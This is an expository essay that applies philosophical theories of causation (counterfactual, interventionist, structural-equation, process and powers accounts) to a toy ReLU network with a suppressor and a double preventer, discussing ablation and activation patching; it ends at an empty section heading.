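# Dependence and production accounts of causation applied to inhibitory pathways in neural networks

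## Neural networks, suppression and the question of what causes an output

Philosophers have two main kinds of account of causation. On dependence accounts, a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred. On production accounts, a cause must help generate the effect, and process theories add that a continuous process must link the two. The accounts agree in most everyday cases. When a thrown rock breaks a window, the window would have stayed whole without the throw, and the rock travels from hand to glass. The accounts differ on events that work by removing an obstacle. If somebody drugs a guard dog and a burglar then empties the safe, the theft may well depend on the drugging, but nothing travels from the dog to the safe.

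Artificial neural networks raise the same problem. Some components of a network affect its output only by suppressing another component that would have blocked that output. A researcher can read and overwrite any number inside the network, and so can find out both what happened and what would have happened had one number been different. But it remains open whether the suppressing component causes the output, and what interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, commit themselves to when they call such a pathway a mechanism.

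### Units, weights and layers

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. In a language model the input is text, cut into pieces called tokens, and the output is a score (a logit) for every token that could come next. Between input and output lie layers of simple units, or neurons. On any given input each unit has a value, its activation, which it computes from the activations of earlier units. It multiplies each of those by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a fixed function. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, x): positive totals stay as they are and negative totals become 0. With two inputs the whole computation is

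activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b)

Training fixes the weights and biases. The activations change with every input.

Suppression is possible because weights can be negative. For example, a ReLU unit with weights of 1 and −2 and a bias of 0 has an activation of 1 when its first input is 1 and its second is 0. When both inputs are 1, the total is −1 and the ReLU turns it into 0. A unit with an activation of 0 contributes 0 to every later unit, whatever its outgoing weights are. Totals of −1 and −50 have the same effect on later units, since the ReLU turns both into 0.

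A component is any part of a network whose value a researcher can read and change. It can be a neuron, an attention head (explained below) or a learned feature, which is a pattern across many neurons that an analysis method has identified. Features are included because single neurons are often poor units of study. One neuron frequently responds to several kinds of thing (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). A suppressor is a component that lowers or blocks an output when it is active.

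### The residual stream

Large language models are mostly transformers, and transformers have an extra piece of architecture that matters here. Each layer contains an attention block, whose parallel attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of ordinary units that works on each position separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the layer in simplified form:

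r(next layer) = r + Attn(r) + MLP(r)

Here r is a long list of numbers at one position in the text. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that the name "residual stream" comes from each layer adding to its input rather than replacing it. The equation is simplified, since real layers also rescale the numbers at various points, but the additive structure is real. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that because contributions add, the output of any component can affect any later component, including ones many layers on. Researchers use the word "circuit" for a small part of this web of connections that is responsible for a given behaviour.

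Suppression in a transformer therefore doesn't require a single negative connection. A component can add numbers to the residual stream that cancel what an earlier component added, or that a later component multiplies by a negative weight. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) mentions such components, attention heads that consistently hurt a model's performance on a task, so that disrupting them improved it.

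### A small network with a suppressor

Five units are enough to show the structure. A driver D pushes the output O up, and a suppressor S pushes it down. A trigger T switches S on, and a further unit P switches S off. The experimenter sets D, T and P directly, and the other two units follow from them:

S = max(0, T − 2P)

O = max(0, D − 2S)

P has no connection to O. Whatever difference it makes to O, it makes through S.

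| Setting | D | T | P | S | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three inputs on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| T and P set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When P, T and D are all on, the total at S is 1 − 2 = −1, so S is 0 and O takes the value of D. If P is removed, S rises to 1 and the total at O is 1 − 2 = −1, so O is 0. If T is 0, S stays at 0 with or without P, so P makes no difference to O.

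P and D also differ in how changes in their values affect O. With D and T held at 1, lowering P from 1 leaves O unchanged until P drops below 0.5. O then falls steadily and reaches 0 when P reaches 0.25. Raising P above 1 has no effect, because P can prevent the loss of output but cannot raise O above D. Raising D from 1 to 2, however, raises O from 1 to 2.

A second version of the network drops the trigger and gives S a constant bias of 1:

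S = max(0, 1 − 2P)

In this default-on version, the suppressor is active on every input unless P silences it. When P is 1, S is 0 and O equals D. When P is 0 and D is 1, S is 1 and O is 0. O therefore depends on P whenever D is 1, and no event in the network has to switch the suppressor on. In the version with the trigger, O depends on P only on inputs where T is active.

### Double prevention and neuron diagrams

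The philosophical name for this structure, double prevention, comes from Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*. Double prevention occurs when one event prevents a second event that would have prevented a third. In Hall's example, an escort pilot shoots down a fighter that would have shot down a bomber. In a network, the relevant event is a component being active on a particular input. With all three inputs on, P is the double preventer because its activity prevents S from becoming active, and S's activity would have prevented O's. Whether P plays this role depends on the input as well as the wiring. When T is 0, every connection is still in place, but S would be inactive even without P, so P has no activity in S to prevent.

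Philosophers usually draw such cases as neuron diagrams. According to *What's Wrong with Neuron Diagrams?*, David Lewis introduced them in 1986, and they have since become common in arguments about causation. Circles stand for neurons, and shaded circles for neurons that fire. An arrow is a stimulatory connection, and a line ending in a dot or small circle is an inhibitory one. Time runs from left to right. Under the rules in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), a neuron at the head of an arrow fires if the neuron at the base fires, unless something inhibits it, and a neuron at the end of an active inhibitory line does not fire.

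The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Long descriptions for some figures in The Metaphysics of Causation* describes a diagram of double prevention with the same wiring as the small network. In the letters used here, arrows run from T to S and from D to O, and inhibitory lines run from P to S and from S to O. All the circles are shaded except S.

Philosophers mostly use these diagrams, despite their name, to picture causal structure in general, whether the case involves pilots, rocks or votes. Hall calls the label "merely picturesque". The encyclopedia entry takes the diagrams more literally, as descriptions of tiny imaginary systems of neurons. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, does the same and then writes equations for them. In his notation, the small network becomes S := T ∧ ¬P and O := D ∧ ¬S. The suppressor fires if and only if the trigger fires and P does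 not, and the output fires if and only if the driver fires and the suppressor does not. The ReLU equations give the same results as long as every input is 0 or 1.

A neuron diagram is still not a model of a trained network. A neuron in a diagram either fires or stays dormant, and inhibition always prevents it from firing. In a ReLU network, inhibition is subtraction, and a strong enough input outweighs it. For example, with T at 3 and P at 1, the suppressor is active. In *Metaphysically Reductive Causation*, Hall and Paul (2013), who use the diagrams heavily, warn that a careless drawing can oversimplify a case or even misrepresent its causal structure. The small network uses the arithmetic of a real network, but its diagram-like tidiness is an idealisation.

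The default-on version also differs from the diagrams in that a suppressor with a positive bias is active when left alone. Gallow assumes that a neuron is dormant by default and stays so until a stimulatory neuron acts on it. Several theories of causation rely on a distinction between default states and departures from them.

### Ablation and activation patching

To find out what a component does, researchers change its value and run the network again. In ablation, they replace the value with a fixed one, called the baseline, that stands for the component's absence. The baseline is usually zero or the component's average over many inputs, and the choice can change the result. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning as an activation.

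Activation patching takes the replacement value from another input. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure with two prompts. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. A second run, on "The Colosseum is in", gives "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved value from the first run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that separates the two prompts. If nothing changes, the information lies elsewhere.

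The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt locates where the model stores the language of the text, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark. They also distinguish two directions of patching, which can give different results. Noising copies activations from an altered input into a normal run, to see which replacements break the behaviour. Denoising copies activations from the normal run into the altered one, to see which replacements restore it.

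The causes that ablation identifies in the small network depend heavily on the procedure. When all three inputs are on and each unit is set to zero in turn, O turns off if the unit is D or P but stays on if it is T. Setting S to zero changes nothing because S is already 0. This ablation therefore identifies the driver and the double preventer as causes, but not the suppressor that P acts through.

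We can also patch between that input and one where P is 0 while D and T are still 1. Copying the altered value of either P or S into the normal run removes O, and copying the normal value of either into the altered run restores it. Copying D changes nothing, because D is the same in both runs. This time the experiment identifies the double preventer and the suppressor but misses the driver. The method is working correctly, since patching traces only the difference between two inputs.

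If the altered input has both D and P at 0, the two directions of patching give different results. Noising either D or P destroys O, but denoising only one of them does not restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same pattern for an AND gate, a circuit that needs both its inputs.

Researchers often summarise such experiments in one number. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define the indirect effect of a component z as

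m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where x is the input, m is some measure of the output, z₁ is the value the component naturally takes and z₂ is the value the experimenter forces on it. With all three inputs on, z₂ = 0 and O itself as the measure, P has an indirect effect of 1 − 0 = 1. D has an indirect effect of 1 − 0 = 1 as well. The unit that feeds the output and the unit that only keeps a suppressor quiet get the same score.

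### Two questions about the same pathway

When all three inputs are on, defenders of dependence accounts say that P causes O, because O would have been 0 without P. Defenders of process theories disagree, because no continuous process runs from P to O. Hall holds that there are two kinds of causation, dependence and production, and that a double preventer is a cause only in the sense of dependence. Other philosophers hold that only some cases of double prevention are causation, depending on further facts about the case.

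All of them can accept every row of the table, so they may seem to be arguing only about a word. Hall and Paul discuss this worry about disputes over causation in general. They think it hasty to assume that people who agree on the fundamental facts have nothing substantive left to disagree about. Even when a dispute is only about which feature of the world to call "causation", they think it can be worth having, because good explanations need good categories.

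The implications of calling the route from P through S to O a mechanism depend on how the word is defined. Mueller and colleagues favour defining a mechanism as a causal chain from cause to effect, so anyone who uses the word in their sense for this route is treating P as a cause of O. They say that researchers in mechanistic interpretability often use the term more loosely, for whatever reverse-engineering a network reveals about how and why it behaves as it does. Sharkey and colleagues count knowledge of a network's mechanisms as understanding if it lets people predict the network's behaviour or achieve other practical goals with it.

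## The dependence view: removing an obstacle is a way of causing

The claim that P causes O because O would have been 0 without P uses an idea that David Lewis put into its standard form in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, he held that an event e causally depends on a distinct event c if and only if e would occur if c were to occur, and e would not occur if c were not to occur. When both events occur, the first condition is trivially true, so only the second needs to be checked. Lewis checks it by comparing possible worlds. "If P were off, O would be off" is true if some world where both are off is closer to the actual world than any world where P is off and O is on.

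In the small network, the closest world where P is inactive keeps D, T and both equations the same, and O is off in that world. O's activity therefore depends on P's, and for Lewis, dependence between distinct events is sufficient for causation. He sets no condition on how one event makes a difference to the other. He also doesn't need to treat S's silence as an event, because P's activity and O's activity both occur and the second depends directly on the first.

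### Chains and influence

Causation doesn't require dependence, on Lewis's view, because a cause may have a backup. Suppose the small network gains a relay R, which carries P's signal to S, and a backup Q, which silences S whenever P fails to:

R = P

Q = max(0, 1 − P)

S = max(0, T − 2R − 2Q)

With P, T and D all on, R is 1 and Q is 0, so R keeps S silent. If P were 0, Q would be 1, S would still be silent and O would still be 1. O no longer depends on P, and a researcher who ablated P would see no change in O. But P was responsible for the silencing in the actual run.

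Lewis deals with such cases by looking for a chain of dependence. R depends on P. O depends on R, because if R had been 0 while P was 1, P would still have kept the backup off and S would have blocked O. (Lewis keeps P at 1 because, in "Causation", he rejects backward reasoning such as "if R had been 0, P would have been 0 too".) Causation is then the ancestral of dependence, meaning that c causes e if one or more steps of dependence lead from c to e. This makes causation transitive, which Hall and others think gives the wrong answer in some cases.

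*Causation as Influence* (Lewis 2000) revised what counts as a step. Suppose a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers, who obey the senior officer, advance. They would have advanced without the major's order, but if he had shouted "Retreat!" they would have retreated. A different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. Lewis therefore says that c influences e if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of c would have led to a range of alterations of e, at least some of which differ from each other.

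D and P both influence O, but O follows every change in D around 1, while many different values of P give the same O. Lewis calls it funnelling when many alterations of a cause lead to the same outcome. He expects a lot of it where a cause produces an absence, since absences don't differ from one another in detail. In the network, the ReLU produces the funnelling. Influence comes in degrees, so a follower of Lewis can say that P is a cause of O, but less of one than D is.

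### Causes as things to intervene on

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines causation through interventions instead of possible worlds. An intervention on X with respect to Y sets the value of X, overriding whatever normally determines it. It must not affect Y except through X, or be correlated with anything that affects Y by another route. X is a cause of Y if, in some circumstances, a possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y's values. X is a direct cause if such a change is possible while every other variable in the model stays fixed.

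Overwriting an activation fits this description closely. The new value replaces whatever the earlier units computed, and it can affect the output only through later units. Setting P to 0 changes O when D and T are 1, so P is a cause of O. It is an indirect cause because changing P can't change O while S is held fixed. But directness depends on which variables the model includes. If a researcher leaves out S and includes only D, T, P and O, P becomes a direct cause of O. The definition applies whether the intermediate unit passes on a signal or becomes inactive.

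The definition so far concerns what can affect what in general. T is a cause of O in this sense because T makes a difference when P is off. For a variable to count as a cause of the output on a particular run, Woodward requires, roughly, that an intervention on it change the output along some route while variables off that route keep their actual values. When all three inputs are on, P passes this test, but T fails it if its only alternative value is 0, because P's actual value of 1 keeps S silent whether T is 1 or 0.

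Woodward's account is circular in a way that Lewis wanted to avoid, because it defines causation in terms of interventions, and an intervention is itself a kind of cause. Somebody with no concept of causation could not learn it from the definition. Woodward accepts this, and it matters little for interpretability, because researchers can carry out the interventions without first agreeing on what causation is. He also argues that some dependence relations are more stable than others, which allows distinctions among causes that the basic definition omits.

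### Triggers, muscles and hearts

A process theorist can accept all these counterfactuals and reply that the definitions are too broad. Schaffer (2000), in *Causation by Disconnection*, answers with cases that hardly anyone would deny are causation.

The first is firing a gun. In a cocked gun, a compressed spring pushes forward and a small catch called the sear holds it back. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way. The spring expands and drives the firing pin into the cartridge, which ignites the powder. One continuous process runs from the finger to the sear and another from the spring to the bullet, but no process joins the two. The sear only stops resisting the spring. The energy that moves the pin was already in the spring, and the energy that moves the bullet was already in the powder. The default-on network has the same structure, with the trigger pull as P, the sear's hold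 as S and the spring as D.

Muscles work in a similar way. In a resting muscle, a protein covers the sites where the pulling fibres would attach. A nerve signal releases calcium, which shifts the protein, and the fibres then attach and pull using energy the muscle had already stored. The calcium removes a block but doesn't supply the force. This happens whenever a person moves a finger, including when they pull a trigger.

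A shot through the heart also kills by disconnection. The bullet need not reach the brain, because it kills the brain cells by stopping the heart from pumping oxygenated blood to them. The shot prevents the blood flow that would have prevented the cells' deaths.

Schaffer's first premise is that pulling a trigger causes a gun to fire, nerve signals cause muscles to contract, and shooting people through the heart causes their deaths. His second is that no continuous process links the cause to the effect in any of these cases. It follows that causation doesn't require such a process. The mechanics of these cases make the second premise hard to deny. Dowe keeps the requirement by denying the first, and calls these cases "quasi-causation".

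If these examples are causation at all, they show that the lack of anything passing from P to O isn't by itself a reason to deny that P causes O. They don't show that dependence always suffices for causation. Schaffer himself says that disconnection is compatible both with theories that define causation by necessary or sufficient conditions and with hybrids that combine conditions with connections. A hybrid theorist might accept that the gun example is causation and still deny that other double preventers are causes.

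The first premise sounds right, and Schaffer also gives an argument for it in a 2004 chapter, *Causes Need Not be Physically Connected to their Effects*, which he describes as an extension of the earlier paper. He points to the roles that causes play. Pulling the trigger explains the shot. Someone who knows that the trigger has moved can predict the shot, and someone who wants a shot can get one by pulling the trigger. The person who pulls it can be morally responsible for what follows. If a relation supports explanation, prediction, planning and responsibility, it is hard to see what more it would need to be causation.

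P meets the first three of these tests. Its activity explains why O is on in spite of T, a researcher who knows D and T can use P's value to predict O, and turning P on is a way to get the output. Responsibility doesn't arise for a unit in a network. Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* (2004), concedes that quasi-causes can explain and can serve as evidence and as means to ends, and that they arguably track moral responsibility as well as causes do. He thinks the distinction between causes and quasi-causes matters only for theory. The two sides therefore largely agree about how a researcher can use P to predict or change what a model does.

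### Structural equations

Computer scientists have turned the dependence view into a procedure. A structural-equation model consists of variables and equations that give the value of some of them in terms of others, which is exactly what the small network is. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models in *Causes and Explanations* (2005) to define actual causation, meaning what caused what on a particular occasion. Halpern published a simpler version in 2015. On that version, X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if three conditions hold:

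1. X = x and Y = y are both true in the actual run.
2. For some other value x′ and some set W of other variables (possibly empty), setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values makes Y different from y.
3. If X is a group of variables, no smaller part of the group satisfies the first two conditions.

With all three inputs on and each unit allowed the values 0 and 1, the results are as follows.

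| Actual value | Change | O after the change | Actual cause of O = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 1 | P to 0 | 0 | Yes |
| D = 1 | D to 0 | 0 | Yes |
| S = 0 | S to 1 | 0 | Yes |
| T = 1 | T to 0 | 1 | No |

The driver and the double preventer have the same status. The set W matters in the network with the backup because changing P alone leaves O on there. If we hold Q at its actual value of 0 and set P to 0, O turns off, so P is a cause in this network too, which agrees with the result from Lewis's chain.

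The 2005 definition is more permissive, because it allows W to take values it didn't actually have, within limits. Suppose T is 0 and P is 1, so that nothing threatens the output. If T is then set to 1, O depends on P, so P is a cause of O under the 2005 definition, even though P had no activity in S to prevent. Under the 2015 definition, P is not a cause by itself, and only the pair "P is on and T is off" qualifies. The 2015 result seems better, because it fits the ordinary thought that an antidote doesn't save someone who wasn't poisoned.

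The table also shows S's silence as a cause, because the definition allows S to be switched on as well as off. Ablation to zero missed this cause. Some philosophers welcome treating activity and silence in the same way. *A structural equations account of negative causation* gives a single theory of causation for events and absences, and rejects the view that the two are fundamentally different. But once one unit's silence counts as a cause, it becomes difficult to say which silences do not.

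### Too many causes

*Causing and Nothingness* (Beebee 2004) argues that a simple dependence account counts too many omissions as causes. Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids, then stops, and they die. They would have lived if she had kept watering them, so on this account her omission caused their death. But they would also have lived if any other neighbour, or a stranger on the other side of the world, had watered them, so the account implies that those people's omissions caused the death too.

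The problem is easy to see in a large language model, where an extreme enough activation in almost any component would probably ruin the output. If S's silence is a cause of O, then by the same reasoning, so is the absence of an extreme activation in each of those components. A list of causes that includes nearly every part of the model on every input is useless.

One reply is to count an absence as a cause only if it is abnormal or violates a norm. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré proposed abnormality, which picks out Flora because she normally does the watering. Stapleton, another legal theorist, argued that duties matter as well. An owner who ignores his dog's eye infection causes its blindness even if he has always neglected the dog. Beebee thinks that a condition combining the two matches ordinary judgments about as well as anyone could hope. She rejects it as an account of causation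 itself, because nobody in her tradition thinks that human norms determine what causes what. Abnormality also depends on which pattern is used for comparison. If Flora always does favours for a month and then gives up, her stopping is abnormal relative to her month of watering but normal relative to her habit of giving up.

A network has no duties, but its components have usual values. A researcher who uses a component's average as the baseline for ablation is in effect measuring departures from normal. Beebee's point about patterns applies here, since the average depends on which inputs are included. In the default-on network, S's silence is unusual if the inputs rarely activate P and ordinary if they nearly always do. For similar reasons, several philosophers have proposed adding information about defaults to structural-equation models. Blanchard and Schaffer criticise this proposal in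 *Cause without Default* (2017).

Beebee also considers counting an absence only if the missing event happens in a reasonably close possible world. Flora's failure to water the orchids would then count, because she might easily have watered them, but the failure of a stranger abroad would not. Beebee objects that any cut-off would be arbitrary and that no single cut-off is likely to suit every case. Lewis's theory of influence faces the same objection, because it refers to "not-too-distant" alterations, and he more or less admits this. In an example he discusses, a fielder catches a ball that was heading for a high, thick wall with a window beyond it. Lewis thinks that whether the catch kept the window from breaking depends on whether people are in a mood to take seriously the possibility that the ball would have got past the wall.

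Contrasts give a more precise way to handle this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views on which a causal claim has a hidden "rather than". In the fullest version, which Schaffer defended in 2005, the claim has four terms: c rather than c* causes e rather than e*. Consider the trigger when all three inputs are on. T's being 1 rather than 0 makes no difference to O. But if T had been 3, it would have outweighed P, and O would have been 0. So T's being 1 rather than 3 causes O to be 1 rather than 0. Whether T is a cause depends on which alternative it is compared with. In an activation patching experiment, the researcher has to specify an alternative by choosing a second input. Barros (2013), in *Negative causation in causal and mechanistic explanation*, argues that describing what needs explaining as a contrast solves the problem of too many causes in mechanistic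 explanation.

Contrasts don't remove the unwanted causes, though. The orchids would have lived if the cow had come in and splashed them, so its staying outside rather than coming in still makes the difference between their dying and their living. Something has to determine which contrasts are worth asking about, and Schaffer thinks context does this. He argues in *Causal Contextualism* (2012) that contrasts are the best way to understand why causal claims vary with the conversation.

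Lewis relies on context too, but he counts all the absences as causes. He says that the absence of nerve gas from the air is keeping people alive, and that nobody mentions it because a true statement can be irrelevant, misleading or already known. Beebee doubts that most people would accept the missing cow as a cause even if asked directly. She acknowledges that this is a claim about how people judge, and she offers no survey to support it.

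Beebee denies that absences cause anything, on the grounds that causation relates events and absences aren't events. She can still say that the orchids died because Flora didn't water them, since an explanation can give information about how an event came about without naming one of its causes. "Kennedy died because somebody shot him" is a true explanation, although there is no such event as a shooting by nobody in particular. But it is then equally true that the orchids died because the stranger didn't water them, and Beebee has to say, as Lewis does, that context makes this explanation unsuitable. She accepts that someone who believes in causation by absence can appeal to context in the same way. Her view allows as many surplus explanations as Lewis's allows surplus causes, so the length of the list gives no reason to prefer her view.

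In *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated*, Meadows (2024) argues that the burden of proof falls on those who deny absence causation, because well-confirmed science often treats absences as causes. For example, in some patients with a congenital heart defect, missing tissue in the wall between the ventricles causes a shortage of oxygen. A theory on which such statements are false needs strong independent support, and Meadows finds none adequate. The argument has some force, but Beebee's revision is milder than it sounds, because she need only give up the word "cause" and can keep every "because", along with every prediction and treatment that cardiologists base on the missing tissue.

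In *The Absent Relata Problem*, Botterill and Lavelle (2013) are dissatisfied with the accounts of Beebee, Dowe and Schaffer. They recommend combining contrastive explanation with research into the processes that produce an effect. In the small network, the contrast would identify P, and the research into production would begin with D.

If Beebee is right that absences are not causes, then S's silence does not cause O's activity, just as the missing cow and the missing nerve gas cause nothing. But P's activity can still be a cause, because P's activity and O's activity are both events and the second depends on the first. To exclude P, a critic has to claim that a causal link between two events must itself consist of something that actually happens between them.

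## The connection view: a cause must be linked to its effect by a process

Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe both make this claim, and try to describe in physical terms what must happen between a cause and its effect. The small network shows why the idea is attractive. With D, T and P all at 1, O receives 1 from D and 0 from S. P's activity changes the total at S and goes no further. Removing P, T and S together would leave O with the same input from the same source, and so the same value. On this view, D causes O's activity, and P only keeps something else from interfering.

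### Moving balls and moving spots of light

Salmon defines a process as anything that keeps a consistent structure over time, such as a ball in flight, a sound wave or a shadow crossing a lawn. Only some processes carry causal influence. His standard example is a rotating spotlight in the middle of a circular building. A pulse of light travelling from the lamp to the wall is a causal process, while the bright spot moving around the wall is a pseudo-process, because each of its positions comes from a new pulse and not from the spot's previous position.

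The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* traces the distinction to Hans Reichenbach, who needed it for relativity theory. A lamp's spot of light on a wall can move faster than light if the lamp is powerful enough and the wall is far enough away. This doesn't violate relativity, because its speed limit applies only to causal processes.

In a 1984 book, Salmon proposed that a causal process is one that can transmit a mark. A mark is a change that a single local interaction makes to a process. The process transmits the mark from one point to another if the change is present at both points and at every stage between them, with no further interventions. A red filter held in the path of the pulse turns the pulse red, and it stays red all the way to the wall. A red filter held against the wall turns the spot red there, but the spot turns white again as it moves on. Salmon believed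 that causal processes were the connections between cause and effect that David Hume had looked for and failed to find.

Nancy Cartwright thought of a case in which the test gives the wrong answer. Suppose somebody puts a red lens on the lamp a few nanoseconds before the spot reaches the filter at the wall. The spot turns red at the filter and stays red afterwards, so it seems to transmit a mark. Salmon could exclude the case only by adding the condition that the spot would have stayed white if nobody had marked it at the wall.

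That condition is a counterfactual, and Philip Kitcher argued that this undermined Salmon's project. If counterfactuals decide which processes are causal, then Salmon had a counterfactual theory that could do without the processes. In *Causality without Counterfactuals* (1994), Salmon gave up the criterion. He kept marking as an experimental method for tracing causal processes, as with radioactive tracers, but no longer used it to define them. The ability to carry a mark is only evidence that a process is already carrying something else.

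### Conserved quantities

Dowe had proposed that the something else is a conserved quantity, such as momentum, electric charge or mass-energy. The total amount of such a quantity in a closed system doesn't change over time. His theory consists of two propositions:

1. A causal process is the world-line of an object that possesses a conserved quantity.
2. A causal interaction occurs where world-lines intersect and exchange a conserved quantity.

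A thrown rock has momentum all along its world-line (its path through space and time) and exchanges momentum with the window, so the throw causes the breaking. A shadow has a shape and a speed but no momentum or energy, so its world-line is not a causal process.

Neither proposition mentions what would have happened otherwise. Salmon illustrates this with a baseball and a nitrogen molecule that hit a window at almost the same moment. He compares their momenta to show that the ball broke the window, rather than asking whether the window would have survived without the ball. The ball brings in about as much momentum as the ball and the broken glass have afterwards, while the molecule brings in far too little.

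Salmon adopted the theory with one main change, which was to require that an object transmit the quantity, not merely possess it. He was thinking of the patches of wall that the moving spot lights up. Each patch has energy while it is lit, but it gets that energy from the lamp, not from the previous patch.

### Prevention and omission as quasi-causation

Dowe doesn't deny that preventing something makes a difference. He defines prevention and omission through causation that would have happened in other circumstances. An event A prevented B if A occurred, B did not, and there was some further event x such that:

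1. A interacted causally with the process due to x.
2. If A had not occurred, x would have caused B.

The absence of A quasi-caused B if B occurred, A did not, and there was some x such that:

3. x caused B.
4. If A had occurred, it would have prevented B by interacting with x.

These definitions concern physical events, and they leave open whether a network that runs as software contains any causal processes of this kind. So suppose the small network is an electrical device. Active units send each other pulses of charge, which are negative when the weight is negative, and a unit becomes active only if the total charge reaching it is positive. With all three inputs on, the four clauses apply as follows.

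| Clause | What it requires in the device | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P's pulse interacts with T's pulse | The two charges combine at S |
| 2 | Without P's pulse, T's would have activated S | The total at S would have been 1 |
| 3 | D's pulse activated O | D's charge reached O, and S sent nothing |
| 4 | If S had been active, it would have prevented O's activity | S's pulse would have met D's at O, and the total there would have been 1 − 2 = −1 |

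So P prevented S's activity, and S's silence quasi-caused O's activity. Dowe also counts the whole route from P to O as quasi-causation, because both ends are ordinary events and something between them is an absence. In his example, a woman hides a man's medicine and so "causes" his death.

P's pulse interacts with T's, and D's pulse activates O. Both are cases of real causation, but neither is a relation between P and O. The definition of prevention also requires a threat, so P prevents nothing when T is 0. In the default-on version, the threat comes from whatever power supply keeps S active.

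Clauses 2 and 4 use counterfactuals again, but Kitcher's objection doesn't apply here because Dowe uses them to define quasi-causation, not causation. The encyclopedia entry reports a different objection from Schaffer: Dowe's theory describes causation only in the actual world, while clause 2 asks what x would have caused in another possible world, where our conservation laws may not hold. This worry seems minor for the device, because an experimenter can turn P off, run the device again under the same laws, and watch T activate S.

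### Does this answer the gun?

On Dowe's account, pulling a trigger only quasi-causes the shot, though nearly everyone would say it causes it. Dowe first defends his account by questioning how much such intuitions can prove. If somebody knew about a planned terrorist attack in London and failed to report it, many people would count that failure as a cause of the attack. They would not count somebody's failure to be in the pub where he would have overheard the plot. Yet the main theories of causation treat the two failures alike, so every theory has to explain away some intuitions. Dowe compares this to Copernicus having to explain why people say the sun rises without having to accept that it literally does.

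Dowe's own explanation has two parts. The first is that people often can't tell whether an event is positive or negative. Holding someone's head under water kills by preventing oxygen from reaching them, though it looks like a clear case of causing a death. Smoking might cause heart disease by blocking processes that would otherwise keep diseased cells from thriving. When people can't tell causation from quasi-causation, they have good reason to use one word for both.

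The second part is that the two relations serve the same practical ends, as Dowe conceded to Schaffer. Dowe reasons that if S's activity would have stopped O, then S's silence helps to explain O's activity and is evidence for it, and keeping S silent is a good way to get that activity. He concludes that when people call something a cause, they mean only that it is a cause or a quasi-cause.

This reply explains most people's judgments well. Somebody who has never heard of a sear probably assumes that the trigger pushes something, and so has no view about whether causes can work by disconnection. The reply is less convincing for a gunsmith, who knows exactly what the sear does and still says that the trigger causes the shot. Only the second part of Dowe's explanation covers the gunsmith, and Schaffer can answer that part by arguing that if quasi-causation does everything people want from causation,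 it has the better claim to the name.

Dowe could answer that he is giving what he calls an empirical analysis, which describes an objective feature of the world rather than the ordinary concept of causation and draws its main support from science. In *Physical causation*, a review of Dowe's book of the same name, Hausman (2002) doubts that this is enough. Physicists can ignore what other people mean by "energy" because energy has a precise role in physics. Causation has no such technical role in any science, so a theory of it must agree with most of our firmest causal beliefs, or it is a theory of something else. Hausman thinks Dowe has a strong case about omissions, because ordinary beliefs about them are shaky, but the belief that triggers cause shots is firm. The gun example therefore doesn't refute Dowe's theory outright, but he has given people who understand guns little reason to stop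 calling the trigger pull a cause.

### Powers

Mumford and Anjum (2009), in *Double Prevention and Powers*, reach the same verdict about double preventers without mentioning conserved quantities. They hold that things have real powers and cause effects by exercising them, often by passing a power on. A hot fire has the power to warm a person beside it, who can then warm something else. A power disposes towards an effect without guaranteeing it, as when a gust of wind stops a struck match from lighting.

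They represent powers as arrows that point towards one of two opposite outcomes, with longer arrows for stronger powers. In the simplest cases the arrows add up. Watering a healthy plant balances the surrounding air's power to dry it out. If the watering stops, the drying power remains and kills the plant. The missing water does nothing, since an absence has no powers. People mention it because the plant used to get water, which would have helped keep it healthy.

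This picture suits a network because units add up positive and negative contributions. If S were active, its arrow at O would point away from activity and be twice as long as D's. When S is silent, only D's arrow remains, so D is the cause. Mumford and Anjum describe double prevention as two failures of causation, which cannot add up to a cause. That description is misleading about the first step, because P successfully exercises a power at S against T's, and they accept that the corresponding collision in their billiard-ball example is real causation. Only the second step, from S's silence to O, lacks a power.

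Defenders of the connection view argue against the dependence view mainly on the grounds that counting double preventers as causes has four unwelcome consequences: whether one event causes another can depend on things outside both of them, a cause need not be joined to its effect by a continuous chain of events, absences can be causes, and causes can act at a distance.

The network illustrates the first of these, since O depends on P only when a third unit, T, is on. Hall's example illustrates distance, since the escort pilot might shoot down the fighter hundreds of miles from the bomber and an hour before the fighter would have reached it.

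Mumford and Anjum admit that people have no firm intuitions about double prevention itself, but argue that intuitions against the four consequences are strong enough to settle the matter. Yet no continuous chain links a trigger pull to the shot, and the pull works through an absence, so the gun case already involves two of the four. Anyone who is more confident that trigger pulls cause shots than that causation needs a continuous chain will draw the opposite conclusion.

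### Production without dependence

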